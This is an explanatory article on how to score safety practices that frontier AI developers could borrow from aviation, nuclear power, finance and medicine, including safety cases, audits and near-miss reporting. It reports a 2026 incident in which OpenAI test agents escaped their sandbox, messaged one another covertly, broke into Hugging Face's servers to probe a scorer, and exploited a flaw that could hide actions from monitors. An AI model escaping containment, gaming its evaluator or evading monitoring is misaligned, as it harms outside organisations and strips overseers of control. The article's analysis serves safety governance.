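# Scoring safety practices that frontier AI developers could borrow from other industries

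## Why AI developers are looking to other industries for safety practices

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. These abilities can cause harm if someone misuses a model or an agent does something nobody asked for. AI companies have had only a few years to work out how to manage such risks, while airlines, nuclear plants, banks, hospitals and oil platforms have had decades to work out how to manage theirs. A borrowed practice is a safety-management routine developed in one of those industries and now proposed for frontier AI developers.

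Some borrowing has already happened. After a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, complained that AI companies were working in isolation and giving old ideas new names, such as calling risk assessment "red-teaming" or "evaluations". It treated the renaming as a nuisance and objected more seriously to safety measures that were out of proportion to the risks.

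### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what it can reach. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high grades. In the internal deployment stage, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. In the external deployment stage, people and organizations outside the company get access to it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

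OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

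Safety decisions therefore fall at several points:

- Before a training run starts or continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing.
- Before a test, when staff choose which safeguards to leave on and what the model can reach.
- Before employees start using the model.
- Before customers start using it.
- After an alarm, when someone has to stop the work or let it run.

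A model can do damage well before its release, which is the most visible of these decisions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of OpenAI's account, employees can give a model used internally access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured the agents' hacking skill, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

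OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some, mostly those given impossible tasks, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around.

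Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the intrusion to July 11–13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and publicly disclosed its part on July 21. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

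There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and found that agents had accessed the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The people leading that response either did not know about the message channel or did not understand what it meant.

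OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the activity. They read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is based on the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident, so it may overstate how well the early July system would have worked. The company also found that training had rewarded some models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which can reinforce that behavior.

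OpenAI stopped the tests, restricted access to the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a new rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked. By then a wider review of its models' activity was under way, and the company has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes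 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the technology. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that talk of a rogue AI deflects some of the criticism from the company. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Cools and the attorney general both focus on what people at the company decided, and safety management in other industries deals largely with decisions of that kind.

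### Six practices and two sets of rules

Proposals for frontier AI developers draw on at least six practices:

- A safety case, long familiar in offshore oil and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.
- Three lines of defense, a model from banking, divides risk work between those who take risks, those who oversee them and internal auditors who check both.
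- An external audit, routine in finance, is an examination of a developer's safety practices or claims by an outside body.
- An independent safety board, best known from aviation, is a body outside management's control that oversees a company's safety decisions or investigates its accidents.
- Near-miss reporting, which aviation built up and medicine later copied, collects events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
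- A safety-culture survey, common in nuclear power and in hospitals, asks employees how their organization treats danger and what priority it gives to safety.

Governments have begun to ask for some of this. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices correspond to both. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new legislation increasingly builds companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements. As a result, a company may have to answer to a regulator for a practice it adopted as an experiment.

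### Why the choice is hard

Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity, and drug regulators can ask for trials with outcomes fixed in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts both with AI, where the possible harms are more varied and less clearly defined. For a danger such as AI help with biological weapons, he found no past incidents to study, no statistics for estimating its frequency, and no proven safety program to copy. The Hugging Face incident has since provided one case of a different danger, agents acting outside human control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified from its models.

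A handful of cases cannot show whether a practice works. Suppose a developer averages one serious accident every two years and a new practice halves that rate. If accidents come at random, the chance of a year without one is 61 percent before the change and 78 percent after it, so a year without an accident is very weak evidence that the practice works. Even if the developer knew its old accident rate exactly, it would need about forty years of records for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. Ten such developers could pool their records and have the same chance after four years. These rates are invented, but if accidents were rarer, detecting an improvement would take even longer. Minor incidents are more common, but counting them helps only if they share causes with serious accidents.

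A commentary in AI Frontiers notes that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. It concludes that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for safety practices, and prefers finance, where a firm can lose millions in seconds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Such frequent change is a serious difficulty for any practice that assesses one particular model, but it matters less for a practice that settles who hears about an alarm and who can stop a test, since those questions stay much the same from one model to the next.

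Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded answers about some risks may be impossible to get until models that clearly pose those risks exist, and that the danger may already be large by then. One of the outside investigators of the July incident, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### Adopting early, or holding back

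Karnofsky proposes that AI companies treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to add certain protections if its models reach certain capabilities. The first of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all carried labels such as "beta", "exploratory" or "early iteration". Critics called them vague. Karnofsky accepts much of this description but argues that the realistic alternative in 2024 was to have almost no risk management until the science matured, a process that took decades in other industries. He gives the same reply to people who would halt AI development until risk management is mature and to people who would delay regulation until then. Trying out imperfect practices may also be the quickest way to gather the data that rigorous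 research needs. He would judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve the open questions.

Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, according to a disclosure the Carnegie Endowment (2024) printed with his article. The merits of his argument don't depend on who makes it, but it favors the companies' own way of working and relies on them to actually make the revisions. By his own account, they had made few public ones by the end of 2024. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, but planned another update only after the Hugging Face incident had caused harm.

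One argument against borrowing practices from other industries is that they would take up the time of scarce specialists. Few people understand both frontier models and safety engineering, and any time they spend preparing documents for an auditor is time they can't spend testing a model or securing a sandbox. After the July incident, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). Help Net Security also reports substantial engineering work, delays to research and an estimated 20 percent more computing for the model use that the company monitors. Those resources went to technical safeguards with a fairly direct effect, whereas a borrowed routine with no proven effect would draw on the same people and budget.

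The other worry is false assurance, where a practice creates confidence in safety without reducing the danger. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that the agents escaped. The company now relies more heavily on monitoring, which has also had gaps. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which conducted the outside investigation, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations had not verified the fixes. Written arguments and staff surveys can mislead a company more easily than technical barriers, which engineers can attack and measure, because nothing visibly breaks when an argument or survey is wrong.

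Despite both worries, companies can adopt a voluntary practice early, provided they keep checking whether it helps and drop it if it does not. Karnofsky concedes that governments find this much harder, since every change to a law means a new political fight and a new agency is difficult to abolish. He suggests laws that require broad features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. That keeps the rules easy to change, but it also lets a company choose the least demanding version.

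## How the practices are scored

Companies can adopt the same practice in very different forms. In an external audit, two consultants might read a developer's policies for a week, or a team of specialists might spend months inside the company with access to unreleased models. The scores apply to the minimum version of each practice, which is the smallest form that still has its mechanism. A mechanism is the chain of steps through which a practice reduces harm. The two consultants' audit would fall below the minimum version if they could not find anything that would change a decision.

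Every practice gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria. The best score is always 5, so a cheap practice scores high on cost. Scores of 2 and 4 fall between the descriptions in the table.

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Months of delay, or a large share of staff | A dedicated team, or a few weeks of delay | A few staff and no delay |
| Reversibility | A statute or charter fixes the practice | A contract or public promise takes about a year to undo | The company can drop it within a quarter |
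| Plausibility of mechanism | At least one link is known to fail | Every link is plausible, but nobody has observed some important ones at AI developers | People have observed every link at AI developers |
| Evidence from other fields | No studies, or null results | Consistent observational studies | Replicated experiments with harm as the outcome |

The scores are judgments, and no panel of experts has reviewed them. Each comes with a low-to-high range and a one-sentence reason, so readers can dispute one score without rejecting the rest.

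### What each criterion covers

Cost includes staff time, delay, computing power and fees. Staff time and delay count most, because qualified specialists are harder to find than money and a three-month delay can use up much of the time in which a model is the company's best.

Reversibility measures how quickly and cheaply a company can drop or change a practice that fails. It depends on both the practice and how the company adopted it. A company can stop a voluntary staff survey next quarter, but it would have to continue one required by law until the legislature changed the law. The scores assume voluntary adoption unless a practice needs a charter or statute to work.

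The drawback of easy reversal is that a company can also drop a practice that works but has become inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some published safety commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. A safety board that the chief executive can dissolve at will is easy to reverse but not very independent.

The mechanism score depends on the weakest step in the process by which a practice prevents harm. For near-miss reporting, an employee has to notice an event and report it, someone has to analyze the report, the company has to change something, and the change has to prevent later harm. If each of these five steps has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 percent. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message channel, but the information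 did not reach the people leading the later response in a form they could use.

The evidence score depends on whether anyone has measured the practice's effect on harm. A study might show that a course for managers led to more incident reports without showing that accidents fell. That would support one step in how the course is supposed to reduce harm, but it would not be enough for an evidence score of 5. Expert approval counts for less. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal for grading AI companies' safety policies, treats expert agreement as a weaker indicator than empirical evidence because experts may be biased.

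A weakness of the evidence scale is that it gives a 1 both to practices nobody has studied and to practices that researchers have tested without finding a benefit. A null result from a good experiment is a reason to doubt a practice, whereas readers can only judge an unstudied practice by its mechanism. The reason given with the score therefore has to state which case applies.

### Evidence from other industries

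Almost all the evidence comes from outside AI, so the evidence score also depends on transfer, which is whether a result from another industry is likely to hold in AI development. Doctors face a similar problem when a treatment has been studied in one group of patients and they want to use it in another. Guideline writers often handle this with GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. According to *Ideometrics*, GRADE dates from 2000 and is now the dominant approach among guideline developers, including the World Health Organization.

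GRADE calls doubtful transfer "indirectness". *GRADE equity guidelines 3* explains it as a comparison of the population, intervention and outcomes in the studies with those the guideline addresses. Reviewers lower their rating of the evidence when these differ. For example, *Effects of acute, subacute, and chronic exercise on plasma s-Klotho levels*, a review of exercise research, lowered the rating by one level for a single source of indirectness and by two levels for more than one.

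The evidence score for a borrowed practice works in much the same way. It starts from the quality of the studies, then loses one point for one serious difference and two points for more than one, although it cannot fall below 1. The differences can lie in:

- The organization. A hospital ward follows standard procedures, while a research team may change its methods every month.
- The form of the practice. A national reporting system under a government agency has powers and protections that a company's internal inbox lacks.
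- The kind of harm. A patient's fall has little in common with an AI agent's attack on another company's servers.

A change of industry counts as a serious difference only if it affects a link in the mechanism. Findings about whether employees report mistakes when they fear punishment may apply quite well to AI developers, whose employees also worry about their jobs. Findings about inspections of nuclear reactors may apply badly, because reactors stay much the same for decades, while a company may replace its AI models every few months.

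If replicated experiments in hospitals showed that a practice reduces injuries, that evidence would score 5 for a hospital. It would score 3 for an AI developer if both the form of the practice and the kind of harm differed in ways that mattered. The size of the deduction is partly guesswork, since nobody has tried most of these practices in both settings and compared the results.

### When a practice is worth trying

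Evidence comes in degrees, but a company either adopts a practice or does not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between the two. For a borrowed practice, the threshold depends on the chance that the practice works and on three amounts:

- p is the chance that the practice works.
- B is the benefit if it works.
- C is the cost of trying it, which the company pays whether or not it works.
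- E is the extra loss if it fails and the company cannot drop it.

If the practice works, the gain is B − C. If it fails, the loss is C + E. Adopting it pays on average when

p(B − C) > (1 − p)(C + E),

which simplifies to

p > (C + E) / (B + E).

Suppose a practice costs 2 units to try and is worth 20 if it works. The units can be dollars or anything else because only the ratios matter. If the company can drop a failed practice without further loss, E is 0 and the practice is worth trying when its chance of working is above 2/20, or 10 percent. If failure would lock the company into a further loss of 10, the chance has to be above 12/30, or 40 percent. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify trying a low-cost, reversible practice, but not writing it into a charter.

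Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic solution, in which treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + net benefit/net harm). In the example with E at 0, the net benefit is 18 and the net harm is 2, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), the same 10 percent.

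Under the rule, people should decide by comparing average gains and losses, but they do not always do so. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians. More of them chose treatment as its benefits grew relative to its harms, as the threshold model predicts. However, a version of the model that allowed for intuition and regret fitted their answers better than the plain calculation. Managers who have just been through an accident may likewise adopt a practice that the calculation does not support.

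The mechanism and evidence scores inform the estimate of p, but no formula converts them into a percentage. This is less of a problem because a company only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point. If that point is 10 percent, the practice is worth adopting whether p is 25 or 35 percent. The company needs a good estimate only when p may be close to the break-even point.

False assurance belongs in E. A developer that trusts a worthless safety case may release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the expected loss grows the longer it trusts the document. Suppose false assurance adds 1 unit to E for every quarter in which a failed practice continues. If the company drops the practice after one quarter, E is 1 and the break-even chance in the example is 14 percent. If the practice lasts ten quarters, E is 10 and the break-even chance is 40 percent. A high reversibility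 score does not guarantee a small E, because a company that is free to drop a practice at any time may still keep it for years if nobody realizes that it failed. Serious accidents are too rare to reveal the failure quickly.

Research on consumer choice supports the general idea that people are more cautious when a choice is harder to reverse. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and an unknown one. The buyer can later exchange the unknown product for the familiar one at a cost. As that cost rises, the buyer gathers more information before choosing and becomes more likely to pick the familiar product. However, a company using a safety practice gets much less feedback on whether it works than a buyer, who can usually judge a product by using it.

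The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a practice would prevent 20 units of harm, only 5 of which would have fallen on the company. With C at 2 and E at 0, the practice is worthwhile for the company only if its chance of working is above 40 percent, while the threshold for society is 10 percent. In July some of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. B and E should therefore include harm to outsiders. A practice can then be worth having even if the company would rather not adopt it, which is one argument for requiring it by law.

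None of the four scores measures B, so a practice with modest scores that might prevent a catastrophe could be a better choice than one with excellent scores that prevents only minor mishaps.

### Why adding up the scores can mislead

Adding up the four scores is not a suitable way to rank the practices, because the scores are ordinal. Like school grades, they give an order but no distances. A 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good, and a step from 1 to 2 on reversibility may matter more or less than a step from 4 to 5 on evidence. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication are undefined on ordinal scales, although risk assessors do both nearly all the time.

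The best-known criticism of this habit concerns risk matrices, tables that combine ratings of a hazard's frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. A matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks, or rate the smaller of two risks as the larger.

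Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill would get a worse severity rating and so be ranked as the higher risk. Yet the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the other.

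Totals can mislead about practices too. A weekly email reminding staff to be careful might score 5 on cost, 5 on reversibility, 1 on mechanism and 1 on evidence, for a total of 12. A practice that scored 3 on every criterion would have the same total. Suppose either would be worth 20 if it worked. If the email costs 1, has no E and has a 2 percent chance of working, it loses 0.6 on average. If the other practice costs 2, has an E of 5 and has a 50 percent chance of working, it gains 5.5 on average. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a low cost should not make up for a very low chance of working.

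The ranking can also depend on how the assessor numbers the levels. Suppose one practice scores 5 and 1 on two criteria, for a total of 6, and another scores 3 and 4, for a total of 7. Krisper lists an alternative numbering in which the five levels count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those numbers, the same ratings total 17 and 12, so the order reverses.

Correlations between the criteria also cause problems. Cox found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated (one tends to be high when the other is low). Reversibility and mechanism may be negatively correlated for practices that restrain management, because a restraint that management can easily remove is weak. Practices that score high on mechanism probably also tend to score high on evidence, so a total that includes both counts some of the same information twice.

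Krisper would abandon ordinal scales and estimate probabilities and losses directly, which is good advice where data exist. For most of the borrowed practices, however, an estimate of accidents prevented at an AI developer would rest on a guess, and a precise figure would hide that. The break-even formula is a compromise because it uses real quantities, but a company can apply it with rough estimates of them.

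### Ranges, dominance and weights

Ranges show some of the uncertainty. If one practice scores between 2 and 4 for evidence and another between 3 and 4, the scores give little reason to prefer either on that criterion. Krisper notes that raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which can make practices look more alike than they are. Written reasons help because a grid of numbers is not always the clearest way to present a judgment. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than text.

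Another check is whether one practice dominates another, meaning that it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The check uses only the order of the scores, so it is valid on an ordinal scale, and the result holds however the criteria are weighted. It comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that differ in several ways. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* places the check right after the analyst fills in the table of options and criteria.

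Dominance usually settles only some of the comparisons. If scores from 1 to 5 were equally likely and independent, one practice would dominate the other in about a quarter of pairs. Six practices make 15 pairs, so about four would show dominance by chance. Dominance also doesn't account for B, and a practice that scores lower on all four criteria might still prevent much greater harm.

For the remaining pairs, an analyst has to decide how much each criterion matters. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* has analysts weight the criteria, rank the options and then run a sensitivity analysis to test how the ranking changes under different assumptions. A practice that stays near the top whether evidence counts for 10 percent of the total or 40 percent is a safer choice than one that ranks high only under a particular set of weights. Changing the weights does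 not solve the problem of adding ordinal scores, so the numbers assigned to the levels are worth varying too.

Existing ratings of AI companies show how much scoring choices matter. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave each company a weighted average between 0 and 100 percent, and the results ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The AI Lab Watch index gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The paper attributes the difference to its focus on explicit written commitments, since other assessments also count things such as safety research. It also acknowledges that reasonable graders might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent, so a one-point lead means almost nothing.

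A panel of experts would be a better check than any of these calculations. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests surveying independent experts, ideally more than 20, or running a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's reasons and can then revise their grades. The ranges for the six practices come from a single set of judgments, so they probably understate how much such a panel would disagree.

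### Decisions without a total score

GRADE's evidence-to-decision tables record separate judgments instead of a total score. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for public health in which a panel judges the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, the cost, the effect on equity, and whether the people concerned would accept the measure and could carry it out. The panel then makes one decision and explains which judgments mattered most.

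Moberg and colleagues give the example of a World Health Organization recommendation on groups in which women identify and deal with problems around pregnancy and birth. The panel judged the benefits moderate, the harms trivial, the costs moderate and the certainty of the effects low. It still conditionally recommended the groups for rural areas with poor access to health services. Moberg and colleagues also list options between full adoption and refusal, such as running a pilot, adopting a measure only in some places, or adopting it while evaluating its impact. An AI developer has the same options. A pilot in one team lowers both C and E, and it may produce the first direct evidence on whether the practice works at an AI company.

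The GRADE tables have no separate entry for reversibility. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* does not grade it either, though it does cover whether companies keep their frameworks up to date. The rubric grades a company's whole safety policy from A to F on each of seven criteria. Its credibility criterion covers both the causal pathway and the empirical evidence, so a policy with a convincing theory and no data could get the same grade as one with good data and an unclear theory. Separate scores for mechanism and evidence show that difference.

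The rubric advises against a single overall grade because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. For people who still want an overall grade, the rubric suggests multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. The advantage of multiplying is that a score near zero in one category drags down the whole result, however good the others are. But the weights would not change any ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same number.

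## Safety cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) follows a Ministry of Defence standard in defining a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use and setting.

An ordinary safety rule specifies what a company must do, such as how many fire pumps to install. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to explain how it will meet that goal. The company must therefore look for hazards that no rule-writer thought of. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the company's argument is sound, which is harder than checking that it installed the required number of pumps.

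### How a company builds a safety case

Suppose a developer plans an eight-week reinforcement learning run in which 20,000 agents will practice fixing software. The developer begins its safety case by limiting the scope to this model, running in this computing cluster for eight weeks with no live internet access. A longer run or a new tool for the agents would need a new argument.

Next, engineers look for hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions from safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this run, agents might attack outside computers or tamper with their own training. Engineers log each hazard and assign someone to deal with it. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named risk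 owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under UK regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company may stop adding protections only when the cost of further protections would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

The authors then state a top claim, break it into sub-claims and attach evidence to each. A very short case about attacks on outside computers might look like this:

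| Part of the case | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: no agent will seriously harm a computer outside the cluster during the run | The two sub-claims | Whether one trick could defeat both protections |
| Sub-claim 1: agents cannot reach the internet | The developer's strongest current model made 300 attempts to get out, and all failed | Whether the model in training will become better at escaping |
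| Sub-claim 2: staff will stop any agent that gets out before it does serious harm | Monitors caught 97 of 100 staged escapes, and a shutdown test took less than a minute | Whether real escapes will look like the staged ones |

The evidence for sub-claim 1 is the weakest part of the case. The developer tested a model that existed before the run, but the claim covers a model that will keep improving for eight weeks. The test also included too few escape attempts. If one agent in a thousand could escape, there would still be a 74 percent chance that 300 independent attempts all failed, and a run with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 escapes. A monitor that catches 97 percent of escapes would then have a 46 percent chance of missing at least one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how reassuring test results can leave a large risk.

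A challenger is a person whose job is to find such gaps before anyone relies on the argument. Here the challenger might persuade the authors to limit the claim to the first week and repeat the escape tests every week on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The authors might also physically disconnect the cluster so that sub-claim 1 depends less on testing.

A manager with the power to stop the run then approves the case, rejects it or approves it with conditions. Approval should lapse when something in the case stops being true. If an engineer connects the cluster to a new service in week three, the people who wrote the case have to revise the argument, and the run may have to stop until they do.

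Real safety cases can be long because they cover both the whole system and its components. Many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to the reasoning and results that support them. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The diagram makes unsupported claims easier to find, but it can't reveal hazards that the engineers left out.

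### Nuclear plants and oil platforms

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Safety cases suit reactors well because an operator runs much the same plant for decades and can keep updating the same case.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster. On July 6, 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. The government put this into law in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy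 to the Health and Safety Executive.

The best available outcome measure is the number of hydrocarbon releases, which are unintended escapes of oil or gas like the one that started the Piper Alpha fire. The Health and Safety Executive recorded far fewer serious releases in the 2010s than in the 1990s, although the number rose in some years. No platform disaster on Piper Alpha's scale has happened in UK waters since.

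It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from safety cases. The Executive started its release database in late 1992, just as the new regime began, so almost no comparable data exist from before then. Over the same period, the platforms also got a new regulator and new rules on fire and explosion, companies ran campaigns with numerical targets for cutting leaks, and North Sea production fell. The record is consistent with safety cases working, but it would probably look similar if these other changes had caused most of the improvement.

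### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's own project team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated the accident and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct close to a fuel tank. This design flaw had been in the aircraft for years, and the safety case was the best chance to find it. The people who wrote it considered fire in that part of the aircraft but misjudged the danger. BAE Systems also left open about 40 percent of the hazards it had identified and left about 30 percent unclassified.

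Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticized it for supporting work it had not properly checked. An adviser appointed to challenge a safety case also needs time to read the evidence and a reason to object.

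The Nimrod safety case may have done harm, because without it the Ministry of Defence would have known that nobody had recently examined the aircraft's hazards as a whole. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed shorter documents that people would use, and wanted to call them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. The Ministry later considered and rejected the change, according to Feakins and colleagues.

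### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases, even when done well, encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because they ask engineers to show that a system is safe. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that it is unsafe by looking for ways it could reach a dangerous state. She also complained that most writing about safety cases gave opinions or advice on preparing them, with very little data on whether they worked.

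The bias matters because almost all the value of a safety case comes from the possibility that it will fail. Suppose 10 of every 100 planned training runs are dangerous and a company approves 95 percent of the safe ones. If the safety cases are written persuasively, it may also approve 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved run is dangerous is then 10 percent, the same as before the review. If a challenger cuts the approval rate for dangerous runs to 30 percent, that chance falls to about 3.4 percent.

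Defenders reply that the bias comes from bad practice and that good practice corrects it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical computer systems, have developed Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires people writing a safety case to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and address each one in the case. Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation, was already criticizing "shelf-ware", or safety cases that nobody consults after approval, in 2008.

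This answers the complaint about bias reasonably well, but it is weaker against the complaint about evidence. If people treat every failed case as bad practice, no accident can count against the method. Defenders would need to compare projects that used good safety cases with similar projects that used something else.

*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), commissioned by NASA, is one of the more serious attempts to find out whether the method works. An assurance case is an argument of this kind about safety, security or another property. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits and gave the supporting evidence, counter-evidence and caveats for each. The study carefully explains why practitioners think these cases help, but interviews and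 a literature review can't measure how many accidents the cases prevented.

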